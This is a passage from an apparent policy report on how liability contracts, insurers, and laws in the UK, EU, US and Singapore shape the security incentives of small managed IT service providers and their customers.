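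Large customers also accept caps. The energy company Drax's contract with the IT firm Wipro limited Wipro's liability to 150% of a year's charges. Lewis Silkin's *In a hurry to deploy your Gen AI or other new tech* (2023) reports that an English court read this as a single limit on all of Drax's claims combined, as Wipro had argued. Wipro calculated the limit at £11.5 million.

A reasonable case for caps is that they keep fees lower, which some customers would prefer. With a 3% yearly chance of a shared breach, full compensation in the example would cost the provider an average of $3,600 per customer a year, or 15% of its fee, against $720 with the cap. The provider would have to charge for the difference. But customers cannot tell whether the lower fee is worth the reduced compensation without estimating the chance of a breach.

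Contracts often exclude some kinds of loss as well as limiting the amount a customer can recover. Winston & Strawn's *Court Rules Vendor Not Liable for Damages After Data Breach* describes a case in which a customer withheld payment from its vendor Silverpop, arguing that Silverpop had failed to keep addresses secure. Silverpop sued for the money, and the customer counterclaimed. The court held that the losses were "consequential", meaning indirect results of the failure, and that the contract barred the customer from recovering them.

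A Massachusetts ruling of February 2026 shows that a contract can limit a customer's damages even when the customer wins the right to sue. Calvary Design Team paid a $4 million ransom after an attacker deleted its stored data, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*. It sued Wasabi, which had sold it storage, and Winslow, a consultant that had helped overhaul its data centre. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, but the judge held that Calvary's loss of all its data counted as damage to property. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) quotes the judge as warning, however, that a clause in Winslow's contract "seriously restricts the damages" Calvary can seek from Winslow.

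Small customers may not have a written contract. A 42-lawyer firm in Sacramento sued its provider, LanTech, for more than $1 million after a ransomware attack, as MSSP Alert's *Law Firm Sues MSP Over Black Basta Ransomware Attack* reports. Their agreement was oral, according to Baird Holm's *The Ever-Expanding Liability of Cyber-Breaches* (2024). An oral agreement may not cap the provider's liability, but the customer has to prove what the provider promised.

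Providers sometimes face large bills. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026) describes a judgment of nearly $4 million in a case over an email breach at a customer of All Copy Products. That is about two years' revenue for the provider in the example. All Copy and its insurer then disputed who should pay. But such cases are uncommon. A lawyer told ChannelE2E that insurance often settles the loss and large customers tend to dismiss a provider rather than sue it.

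### Clorox and Cognizant

The cleaning-products company Clorox is far larger than the organizations this report covers, but its dispute with the IT firm Cognizant is about who was responsible for an ordinary precaution, checking a caller's identity before resetting a password. Cognizant had run Clorox's staff help desk, including password resets, since 2013. In 2023 an intruder phoned the help desk, posed as an employee and got new credentials, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox sued Cognizant in California in July 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the complaint includes partial transcripts in which help-desk staff appear to reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name.

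Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had performed reasonably. Its spokesman called Clorox's own security "inept", according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. Each company blames the other for failing to stop the intruder, and both could be partly right. Checking a caller's identity was the help desk's job, but limiting what one stolen account could do may have been Clorox's.

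In March 2026 a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the $380 million suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling did not decide who was at fault.

Clorox could make its case because it had recordings of the calls, which were evidence of work it could not otherwise have observed. The dental practice would probably have no recording of what its provider's technician did, and no budget for a long lawsuit.

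### When insurers sue together

Many small organizations each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. When attackers stole data from Blackbaud, a software company that hosts donor records, insurers paid its customers about $2.2 million for investigations and other costs. That averaged about $22,000 for each of the 97 schools and charities, an amount lawyers' fees could easily exceed.

In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court let insurers bring 97 customers' contract claims together without setting out the facts of each customer's claim at the start, because the customers had signed identical contracts and alleged the same failures. Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick's *Delaware Supreme Court Expands Cyber Liability Exposure* predicts more such suits against managed service providers and more pressure to settle.

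The firm also advises providers to write clear caps and exclusions into their contracts, which could undo much of the effect. Because the insurers are asserting their customers' rights, limits in the customers' contracts can bind the insurers too, and the court noted that Blackbaud could still raise such limits later. Blackbaud had already paid $49 million to settle with the states and $3 million to the federal securities regulator, together about 24 times what these insurers had paid out. Public authorities therefore gave Blackbaud a much stronger financial reason to be careful than these claims did.

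Insurers also sue providers over losses at a single customer. A Chubb company paid more than $500,000 after a ransomware attack on CoWorx, a staffing firm, then sued two of CoWorx's suppliers. It alleges that one never set up two-step verification, although the contract clearly required it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025). Insurers increasingly look for such failures, according to the National Law Review (2025). A provider that expects an insurer to read its logs after an attack has a reason to do what it promised.

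### Do insurers reward better providers?

An insurer could also reward better security before any loss occurs. If a safer provider cut each customer's yearly chance of a $120,000 loss by one percentage point, an insurer could take $1,200 off each customer's annual premium. The 80 customers would save a total of $96,000 a year, and the provider could raise its fees to capture part of that saving. This would largely solve the incentive problem in the example.

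To do this, the insurer would have to know which providers were safer. A provider with a 2% yearly chance of a shared breach has an even chance of going 34 years without one, so the insurer would learn very little from its claims record. The insurer would have to inspect thousands of small firms instead. Anderson and Moore described the hope that insurers would price security and gather data on it, but in 2006 they found the market underdeveloped, partly because many customers could suffer losses at once.

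The cyber insurance market has grown since then, and some insurers now want customers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. This rewards customers for having basic controls, some of which their providers may run. But there is little public evidence that using a better provider lowers a small firm's premium, and falling prices make it harder for insurers to impose security requirements.

### Tool vendors

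Anderson explains that software companies in fast-growing markets neglect security because the first product to win many users has a great advantage, so it makes sense to release early and fix the product later. Vendors also want other programmers to build on their product, and strict access controls make that harder. The RMM+ add-on in the SCKit campaign fits this pattern, since it traded sign-in checks for convenience.

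Providers cannot easily punish a vendor by leaving. If replacing the management software takes half an hour per computer at $60 an hour, a provider with 1,600 computers would spend $48,000 to switch, so it may reasonably stay with a vendor whose security is somewhat worse.

Vendors can also limit their liability to a provider's customers through the provider's contracts. Barracuda, which supplied email archiving to the hosting company Fusion, required Fusion to include liability limits in its customer contracts. Fusion left them out of its contract with Zoll, a medical company whose data leaked in a 2018 breach at Barracuda. Zoll settled with the people affected. Pierce Atwood's *First Circuit Rejects Post-Data Breach Indemnification Claims Against Technology Vendor* reports that Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda both failed. Fusion's contract claim failed because Fusion had omitted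 the required limits.

Publicity puts more pressure on vendors. Anderson and Moore cite Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors fixed flaws faster after public disclosure. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. These results give some support to both sides in the argument between Sean Bales and N-able.

### Charging per user

Many providers charge a fixed monthly fee for each user, for example $100 for each of a customer's 20 staff. Because the fee is fixed, the provider has to deal with each infected laptop at its own expense. This gives it a better incentive to prevent infections than a repairer, who earns more when computers break.

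The fixed fee gives providers less incentive to prevent rare disasters. Monitoring at $5 per user per month would cost $96,000 a year for 1,600 users. If it cut the chance of a shared breach by two percentage points, it would prevent an average of $192,000 in losses. But it would save the provider only $76,800, even if a breach destroyed its business. The provider might therefore offer monitoring as an optional extra, and a practice manager who couldn't judge its value might decline it.

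A provider that charges per user also earns nothing extra for removing a forgotten add-on or replacing an old application credential. Per-user pricing gives the customer a small reason to let two receptionists share an account, which would save $1,200 a year but make a suspicious sign-in harder to trace.

### How much discipline the market already provides

Defenders of the present market can say that providers depend on their customers' trust, that customers can leave, and that insurers and courts punish carelessness. The best survey evidence for this view comes from CyberSmart, which sells security and compliance products through providers. It surveyed 350 British and Irish providers about their business in 2026. ITPro's *MSPs shift towards compliance as SMBs prioritize rising costs* reports that 70% had noticed more scrutiny from customers. That share was down from 77% a year earlier,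 but most providers still saw scrutiny rise. The survey also found that 61% had customers who expected help with compliance, which gives providers a way to earn money from better security.

The same survey suggests that customers worry less about the risk from the provider itself. CyberSmart asked providers what their customers saw as the greater threats, and 46% named inflation and rising costs, 41% ransomware and malware, 37% new AI threats and only 25% supply chain risks. ITPro presents the 46% as a share of customers, but it is the share of providers who thought their customers held this view. The gap between costs and ransomware could also be chance in a survey of this size. Still, a customer that worries mainly about costs is unlikely to ask for a more expensive contract.

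Three-quarters of the providers in CyberSmart's survey reported at least one breach in the previous year, and 54% reported two or more. Most of these breaches were presumably minor, or customers never heard of them. If a breach usually ruined a provider, few of these firms would have survived to answer the survey. CyberSmart benefits if breaches seem common, so the true share may be lower, but it would have to be far lower to be consistent with the idea that most security failures damage a provider's reputation.

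Customers can switch providers, but not always easily. The Boston law firm Melick & Porter accused its former IT vendor of holding its systems and data hostage when it switched providers, and the two settled in 2025 (Manganis, 2025, *Boston Firm, IT Vendor Settle Fight Over Data*). Even an easy switch helps only if the customer can tell that the next provider is safer. Otherwise, competition favours the provider with the lowest price and the quickest help desk.

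The market probably punishes slow service, broken promises that leave written evidence, and disasters that customers can trace to the provider. It gives providers much less incentive to take precautions such as separate administrator accounts, which customers cannot see and which protect against breaches that may not happen for decades. Large customers can send their own inspectors to check for these precautions. A practice with 20 staff could ask for the results of the last full restore test, which would at least show whether the provider had done one.

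## Laws that apply to managed service providers

A law can require a provider to test its backups even if the dental practice never asks about them. Whether such a law covers a provider depends mostly on the provider's size in Britain and the European Union, and mostly on its customers in the United States, where a provider acquires duties when it works for a hospital, a lender or a weapons maker. Which test applies makes a large difference to a provider with 12 staff and 80 small customers, including the dental practice.

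### The UK bill and its timetable

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. That version, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), would amend regulations from 2018 that already cover operators of essential services, such as water and transport, and some online services. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee debated it on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Business Quarter reports that the Lords were due to examine the Commons' own changes on 7 December. Both houses must agree on one text before the bill can become law.

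Most of the duties would start later still. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the main reforms need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. The government plans to phase in the duties and consult on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, does not expect the law to have much practical effect until about 2028. Until then there can be no inspections or fines to study, and some details below may change.

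### What a covered provider would have to do

Under the bill, a covered provider must identify the risks to the systems it uses to serve customers and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against them. The bill leaves specific controls, such as separate administrator accounts or monthly restore tests, to later regulations and to guidance from the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The Commissioner would also supervise providers. As introduced, the bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures, and £10 million or 2% for others.

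A covered provider that discovers a serious break-in must send the regulator a short notification within 24 hours, identifying the provider, the service and the incident. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the discovery. The National Cyber Security Centre also receives the notifications. The provider must report a significant compromise even if every customer's computer is still working, because an intruder with a stolen credential may disrupt nothing for days.

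After submitting the full report, the provider must work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, give them the relevant details and keep them informed. A customer could therefore hear nothing until Monday without the provider breaking the rule, although the rule doesn't prevent the provider from phoning customers on Thursday night. In the SCKit campaign, the intruder reached all 288 computers in about 90 minutes, so a notice on this timetable would help customers find and remove an intruder but would rarely keep one out.

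A warning that tells staff to change their passwords looks a lot like a phishing email. The email company Exclaimer, which has an interest in the subject, found that 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A provider could agree with its customers in advance on a phone number they can call to check that a warning is real.

It is not yet clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, describes changes that widened the information firms must consider when deciding whether to report. A wider test would give officials a fuller picture of attacks through providers, which nobody currently counts, but would also mean more paperwork during an emergency.

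### The size threshold

The bill excludes micro and small enterprises, as the European Commission defined them in 2003. A firm is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The provider with 12 staff and annual revenue of $1.92 million is far below both limits.

Ownership can affect whether a provider is in scope, because the definition generally adds together the staff of companies under common control. If an investor bought five 12-person providers, the group would have 60 staff, and all five could come into scope.

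In the Commons committee debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), the opposition's spokesman cited government research that put 1,500 to 1,700 of about 11,000 providers, or roughly one in seven, in scope. Another MP objected that a count of firms can mislead if one large company has most of the market and nine small ones share the rest. Large providers take most of the sector's revenue, but revenue share doesn't show how many customers they serve, because one contract with a supermarket chain can bring in as much money as contracts with hundreds of dental practices.

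Nobody has published how many small organizations use exempt providers. If the roughly 9,400 firms outside the threshold averaged 40 business customers each, they would serve about 376,000 businesses. That would be more than half of the roughly 680,000 businesses that have an external security provider, though the two groups are not quite the same. The average of 40 is a guess, but an average of 20 would still mean about 188,000 businesses with an exempt provider.

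MPs from different parties questioned the use of size to decide which firms the law covers. One argued that the real risk lies in a provider's privileged access and in how many customers depend on it. Another, who had worked in technology, said that headcount was a poor measure of scale in that industry. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed that size was only "one proxy for risk" and an imperfect one. He said regulators could bring important small firms under the law individually, as critical suppliers.

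### Critical suppliers

A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if the company directly supplied an operator of essential services, or supplied a digital or managed service provider that the law covers. An incident at the company would also have to be able to disrupt that customer's service, and the disruption would have to be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life in at least part of the UK.

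The 12-person provider would almost certainly not be designated. Dental practices, accountants and letting agents are not operators of essential services under these rules, and even an attack on all 80 customers would not cause the level of disruption that designation requires. If the same 12 people also ran the computers of a hospital trust, a regulator would have a reason to designate them. The power therefore does not cover small providers that could harm many small organizations but no large service.

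Designating a supplier as critical may also achieve less than the term suggests. A written submission to the Commons committee complained that a regulator could designate critical suppliers without corresponding baseline duties. Ministers could add such duties through secondary legislation, so the effect of designation depends largely on what that legislation requires.

MPs proposed an amendment that would have limited concentration more directly. It would have barred a covered provider from serving so many customers in one sector that an incident could seriously disrupt the country, and required a provider that already had too many to end contracts. The opposition's spokesman doubted that this was desirable, because it would restrict customers' choice when cyber security specialists are scarce. The amendment would not have affected the 12-person firm, which is exempt.

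### Arguments over the definition

Narayan said the definition of a managed service had been widely welcomed after long consultation with industry. The opposition's spokesman said several providers and trade bodies found it too broad, and predicted that firms unsure whether the law applied to them would assume it did not.

A UK House of Lords amendment would have narrowed the definition to exclude, among others, help desks that do not actively administer customers' systems. It defined privileged access as the ability to change a system's configuration, install software on it or exercise administrative control over it. That access is close to what makes a compromised provider dangerous. But the wording could start new disputes. For example, Cognizant's help desk for Clorox could reset passwords, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as administration.

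### Official estimates of cost

Research for the UK government estimated that a significant cyber attack costs a business over £190,000 on average, and that such attacks cost all businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of national output, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. These figures imply about 77,000 significant attacks a year. Most of the harm would continue under any law that covers only 1,600 providers and some essential services.

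One MP also criticized the government's estimate of what the law would cost firms, saying the impact assessment priced a contract lawyer at £34 an hour when £300 to £500 was normal. The lower figure looks more like a staff lawyer's wage than a law firm's fee. If covered providers hire outside lawyers to rewrite their contracts, that cost could be nine to 15 times as large as the government expects.

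### AI in the UK bill

The government at first opposed mentioning AI in the reporting rules. When an MP proposed it in committee, the minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give too much weight to one source of risk, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He had also argued in committee that AI was already covered, because providers must have regard to the "state of the art", which includes attackers' tools.

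In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that ministers would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against new AI threats. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and an industry consultation would follow.

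Providers will find it difficult to report whether an attacker used AI, because sign-in logs are rarely enough to tell. If providers had to tick a box for AI use, many of their answers would be guesses. Specialists could compare cases if providers submitted the logs themselves instead.

The amendments also left some doubt about whether the bill covers AI products. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services to find out whether the list already included chatbots and the models behind them. The answer would matter to a provider whose ticket-sorting agent runs on another company's model.

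### NIS2 in the European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers managed service providers and managed security service providers. It normally applies only to medium-sized and larger firms, using the same size definition as the UK bill. A member state can include a smaller firm that is, for example, the country's only provider of an essential service. The 12-person provider would almost always be exempt.

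Covered firms must manage their risks in ten areas, including incident handling, backups, suppliers and access control. The directive also makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing these measures. After a significant incident, the provider must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It must also tell affected customers "without undue delay" if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. On paper, customers are told sooner than under the UK bill, which has the provider send its full report to the regulator first.

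The maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for a large provider, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for a medium-sized one. The directive imposes no duty specific to AI. Its preamble mentions AI mainly as a tool that could help detect and prevent attacks.

EU directives leave much of the detail to each country, which would be awkward for providers that work across borders. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 therefore sets common technical requirements for managed service providers and several kinds of online business. These companies must closely control administrator accounts, keep and review logs, install security fixes within a reasonable time, and test whether they can restore their backups. A small client such as a dental practice cannot check most of these precautions for itself.

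The regulation also defines a significant incident. A provider has one if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if an outage affects more than 5% of its EU users for more than an hour. A financial loss of €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, can also be enough. For a provider with 8,000 EU users and a turnover of €6 million, the limits would be 400 users or €300,000. A malicious break-in that compromises the security of customers' data can count even without an outage.

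Member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. The deadline was 17 October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had finished. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Until the late countries passed their laws, the implementing regulation set out technical requirements for providers, but no national authority in those countries had full powers to enforce them.

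In January 2026 the Commission proposed amending NIS2 to simplify it and reduce compliance costs. The proposal includes lighter supervision for companies somewhat larger than medium-sized. These changes would help firms that NIS2 already covers, but would not extend it to the small providers it currently excludes.

The German government expected its version to cover about 29,500 organizations, up from about 4,500, and to cost businesses around €2.3 billion a year. Divided evenly among the 25,000 newly covered organizations, that is about €92,000 each per year. A hospital or a power company will spend far more than a provider with 60 staff, so the average is not a useful estimate for managed service providers. There is still no good evidence on whether customers of covered providers have suffered fewer attacks.

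### Data protection law has no size threshold

Providers below these thresholds still have security duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart apply to any firm that handles personal data on another organization's behalf (a "processor"). The dental practice's provider has only 12 staff, but it is a processor because it backs up patient records and can open them. It must protect the data appropriately and tell the practice about a breach without undue delay. The practice must then tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

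In March 2025 the Information Commissioner fined Advanced, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. Attackers had entered its systems in 2022 through an account without two-step verification, and the breach affected the data of 79,404 people. It was the first British fine of this kind against a processor. Seven months later the regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach affecting 6.6 million people. Capita had received an alert within ten minutes but took 58 hours to isolate the infected device.

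These cases show that Britain already punishes some careless providers. But both companies were large, and the regulator acted after a breach had exposed many people's data. The regulator would have no obvious reason to inspect a 12-person firm whose technicians all share one administrator password until somebody misused that password. The law also concerns personal data, so it gives little protection to an engineering customer whose drawings and machine settings are encrypted by an attacker.

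The Information Commissioner published guidance on AI-enabled attacks in spring 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Small providers could use it, but guidance of this kind does not create new legal duties.

### American health rules

The United States has no general security law for managed service providers. Its rules depend on what the customer does, and some cover very small firms.

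If the dental practice were in Ohio and sent claims electronically to insurers, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would apply to it. It would also apply directly to the practice's provider, as a "business associate" with access to patient records, and it has no exemption for a firm with 12 staff. The provider would have to assess its risks, control who can open the records and keep recoverable copies. It would also have to report a breach of unsecured records to the practice within 60 days at most, and the practice would have to tell patients. Penalties can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision.

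The US health department has used this power against suppliers. In January 2025 Virtual Private Network Solutions, a Virginia company that hosted data for healthcare customers, agreed to pay $90,000 after a ransomware attack. In 2020 CHSPSC, which supplied IT and other services to hospitals, agreed to pay $2.3 million over a breach that affected more than six million people. There are a handful of such settlements a year, and they come years after the attack, so a small provider probably worries less about them than about losing a customer.

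HIPAA also does not protect customers outside healthcare. A provider might set up careful controls for a dental practice and omit them for a letting agent, although using the same controls for every customer would be simpler. A console that can reach both customers needs protection in any case, because it can open the patient records.

### Supplier rules in finance and defence

The provider also serves an accountant who prepares tax returns, which makes the accountant's firm a financial institution under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule. The accountant must choose service providers that can protect customers' information, and must write security duties into their contracts and check on them periodically. Firms with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some parts of the rule, but not from these requirements. If a breach exposes the unencrypted records of 500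 or more people, the accountant must tell the commission within 30 days.

This makes an accountant who may know nothing about computers responsible for supervising the provider. The accountant can ask for a certificate or a completed questionnaire but, like the dental practice, will have trouble telling whether the answers are true. American banks are better placed because their regulators can examine some of the companies that serve them. Since 2022, a bank's service provider has also had to warn the bank as soon as possible about any incident that seriously disrupts the provider's services for four hours or more.

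Defence contracts are much stricter. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires contractors of any size, including small machine shops, to prove that they protect sensitive government information. Many contractors with technical data must meet 110 requirements, and outside assessors are scheduled to check more of these contractors from November 2026.

The shop's provider does not always need its own certificate, but assessors examine the provider's services as part of the shop's assessment, so a provider with poor security can make the shop fail. The shop must also report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours. A contractor that breaks the rules can ultimately lose its contract, and one that lies about its security can be sued for defrauding the government. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. Among other failings,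 MORSECORP admitted that it had let an outside company host its email without making sure the company met the required standard.

The Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment and the related paperwork would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The estimate excludes the cost of security measures, which earlier contract rules already required. A provider with one defence customer paying $24,000 a year would collect $72,000 in that time, so it would lose money by getting its own certificate for that customer alone. It might reasonably drop the customer, and a specialist with 50 defence customers would take over. The rule could therefore improve security for defence firms while concentrating them in fewer providers.

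### Louisiana's register

In 2020, Louisiana passed a law regulating providers, after attackers hit school districts and state agencies the year before. Any provider that manages computers or security for a public body in the state must register with the secretary of state, whatever its size. It must report an incident affecting a public body within 24 hours of discovering it, and a ransom payment within ten days. Public bodies may not hire an unregistered provider.

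Our 12-person firm would have to register if one of its 80 customers were a small town or a school board. The other 79 would gain little, since the law sets no security standard and doesn't require providers to report incidents affecting private customers. Registration shows who the provider is and who runs it, but careless firms can register too. Officials would at least have a list of firms to call when a vendor announces an urgent fix. No published study appears to have examined whether the register has led to faster warnings or fewer attacks.

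### Singapore's licences

Since April 2022, Singapore has required a licence to provide penetration testing or to monitor other organizations' systems for threats. The requirement covers companies, individuals and resellers, so a 12-person provider that buys overnight monitoring from a specialist and resells it to the dental practice would need a licence. If the provider only looked after laptops, email and backups, it would not need one, although it would have just as much power over the practice's computers.

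Licence holders must have managers who are fit for the job and must keep records of their work. A two-year licence costs a business S$1,000, which is unlikely to keep firms out. Working without a licence can lead to a fine of S$50,000, two years in prison or both. The licence conditions mainly concern the firm's honesty and competence. They do not create a 24-hour reporting system like the one in NIS2, and they have no provision specific to AI.

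Singapore's government said the licences should help buyers who cannot judge a security firm's quality, which is almost exactly the hidden-quality problem. Licensing can exclude people with a record of fraud, but a licence is weaker evidence that a firm will notice an intruder overnight. No public evaluation shows whether customers of licensed firms are safer.

### The 2022 joint guidance

In May 2022, agencies from Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published a joint advisory as a voluntary alternative to legal duties. It contains many of the details missing from the baseline duties that critics in the UK Parliament consider weak.

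Under the advisory, providers should require two-step verification, keep their most important logs for at least six months, and never reuse administrator credentials across customers. Customers should have these requirements written into their contracts. The advice applies to firms of any size, and a careful owner could start on it right away.

Six months of logs, which the advisory recommends keeping, might have shown whether attackers used a new N-central flaw in September 2026. But providers face no penalty for ignoring the advisory, and no agency counts how many follow it. It came out six months before ChatGPT and does not deal with AI, although most of its advice works against an AI agent as well as a human intruder.

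### The 12-person provider under each set of rules

| Rules | Do they cover the provider? | Who must hear about an incident, and when | Main penalty | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill (not yet law) | No, unless a regulator designates it | Regulator in 24 and 72 hours, then customers | £17 million or 4% of turnover | Amendment tabled in October 2026 |
| NIS2 | No, with rare exceptions | Authority in 24 and 72 hours, customers without undue delay | €10 million or 2% of turnover for large firms | In the preamble, mainly as a defence |
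| UK and EU data protection law | Yes, for personal data | Customer without undue delay | Fines linked to turnover | No specific security duty |
| HIPAA | Yes, for the dental practice's records | Customer within 60 days | About $2 million a year per provision | No specific duty |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Through the accountant's contract | The accountant tells the FTC within 30 days of a large breach | Action against the accountant | No specific duty |
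| CMMC and defence contracts | Only through a defence customer | The customer tells the Defense Department in 72 hours | Loss of contracts, fraud suits | No specific duty |
| Louisiana's law | Only with a public customer | State officials in 24 hours | Loss of public contracts | No |
| Singapore's licences | Only if it sells monitoring or testing | No general 24-hour duty | S$50,000 and two years in prison for working unlicensed | No |
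| 2022 joint guidance | Yes, voluntarily | As the contract provides | None | No |

The UK bill and NIS2 are the two laws that most clearly address managed service providers, but neither covers this provider. The rules that do cover it protect particular kinds of records or customers. An American provider that serves a dentist, an accountant and a machine shop could have three sets of duties for the one console it uses to manage them. A British provider with the same customers would be bound by data protection law and its contracts.

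### Tool vendors

A government could still protect the 12-person provider's customers by regulating the software the provider uses. The UK bill does this only in part. A vendor that hosts its management console online probably counts as a cloud service, which the existing regulations cover if the firm is at least medium-sized. A vendor that sells the same software for providers to run on their own servers is harder to bring under the regulations. The 2021 Kaseya attackers broke into only the servers that providers ran themselves, so the regulations would have best covered Kaseya's hosted service, which was not breached.

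Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed closing this gap. Their amendment, published by the UK Parliament, would have added companies that create, distribute or support software to the bill's definition of a digital service provider. Without the amendment, a regulator could still designate a tool vendor as a critical supplier, because vendors sell directly to the medium and large providers the bill covers. The regulator would have to show that a failure could cause significant disruption, which is much easier to show for a product on hundreds of thousands of computers than for one local provider.

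Ministers also sought powers to restrict suppliers that they consider a security risk, through late amendments described in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026). These powers suit suppliers that the government distrusts, but they are a clumsy way to deal with a trusted vendor that takes 81 days to fix a flaw, because banning its product would force every provider that uses it to switch.

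The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further in regulating the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. It must also tell users what they can do to protect themselves. The main duties, including secure design and security fixes, begin in December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

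The act applies to products sold in the EU wherever their makers are based, so an American vendor with European customers has to comply. The new reporting duty was written for companies like N-able, whose N-central software attackers began exploiting in November 2026. It is too early to say whether the duty speeds up fixes. If it does, the 12-person provider would get the same update on the same day as a provider with 5,000 staff, but would still have to install it.

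## Should policy work through providers?

The case for protecting small organizations through their managed service providers rests on five premises:

1. Small organizations cannot meet AI-enabled attacks alone.
2. Providers reach enough of them.
3. Providers can improve their security at lower cost than anyone else.
4. Legal duties on providers would raise security and not merely prices.
5. Those duties would not make concentration worse.

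The argument can hold even if a premise is only partly true. For instance, if providers reach half of small organizations, a government can still work through them for that half and find another way to help the rest.

### Can small organizations cope alone?

Most of the defences that stop AI-enabled attacks are cheap, so there is good reason to doubt that every small organization needs a provider. A charity that keeps all its files in a cloud service can turn on passkeys and automatic updates in an afternoon, and anyone can phone a supplier to check new bank details. AI can help too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. That is about one message a month for every 60 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI does not say how often the answers were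 right.

But somebody has to keep doing these simple things and notice when they stop working. Security updates are usually free, yet most British charities have no policy of installing them promptly. An owner could give the job to an AI agent, but the agent would have administrator rights and the owner would have to supervise it. The premise holds for an organization like the dental practice, with its own server, 20 accounts and no IT staff, but it is much weaker for a sole trader who works from a phone.

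### Do providers reach enough of them?

About half of British businesses and a quarter of charities have an outside security provider. Many of those without one have little money or little interest in security, and if a new duty on providers raised their fees, more organizations could go without. Working through providers is therefore an odd first step for a government that mainly wants to help the least protected organizations.

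However, there are far fewer providers than customers. Britain has 12,867 providers and roughly 680,000 businesses that use an outside security provider, so a government working through providers would contact one for every 53 businesses. It would lose much of this advantage if it exempted small providers, as the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does.

### Is the provider the cheapest place to act?

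The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply, bear their cost. A provider seems a natural candidate, because it can test an update once for 80 customers. But a tool vendor can do some things once for thousands of providers. If 25,000 providers each spent two hours at $60 an hour turning on a safe setting, they would spend $3 million. A vendor might spend $200,000 to ship the product with the setting on, which would also protect the customers of providers that would never have turned it on.

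A vendor still cannot manage one practice's accounts or test its backups, so which party can do the work at the lowest cost depends on the task. Vendors should handle settings that nearly everyone needs, providers should handle accounts, backups and emergencies, and the bookkeeper still has to phone the supplier. If a law made the provider responsible for all of this, the provider would do the bookkeeper's work badly and would charge more than the vendor for the same settings.

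### Would duties raise security or only prices?

A provider can satisfy many rules by writing documents. In the earlier example of a provider with 80 customers, a precaution cost $60,000 a year and prevented an average of $96,000 a year in losses. A duty to take that precaution would cost more than it saves if audits, forms and legal advice exceeded $36,000 a year. A half-time compliance employee could cost most of that. Customers would probably pay for this through higher fees, up to $450 each per year.

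Some duties are easy to check, though. In 2021 DIVD's volunteers counted exposed Kaseya servers by scanning the internet, and a regulator could look for outdated management servers the same way. It could also pick one customer at random and ask the provider to restore that customer's files while an inspector watches. Rules like these are harder to satisfy only on paper than a duty to take "appropriate" measures. Even so, this premise has the least evidence, because the laws written for managed service providers are too new to judge or not yet in force.

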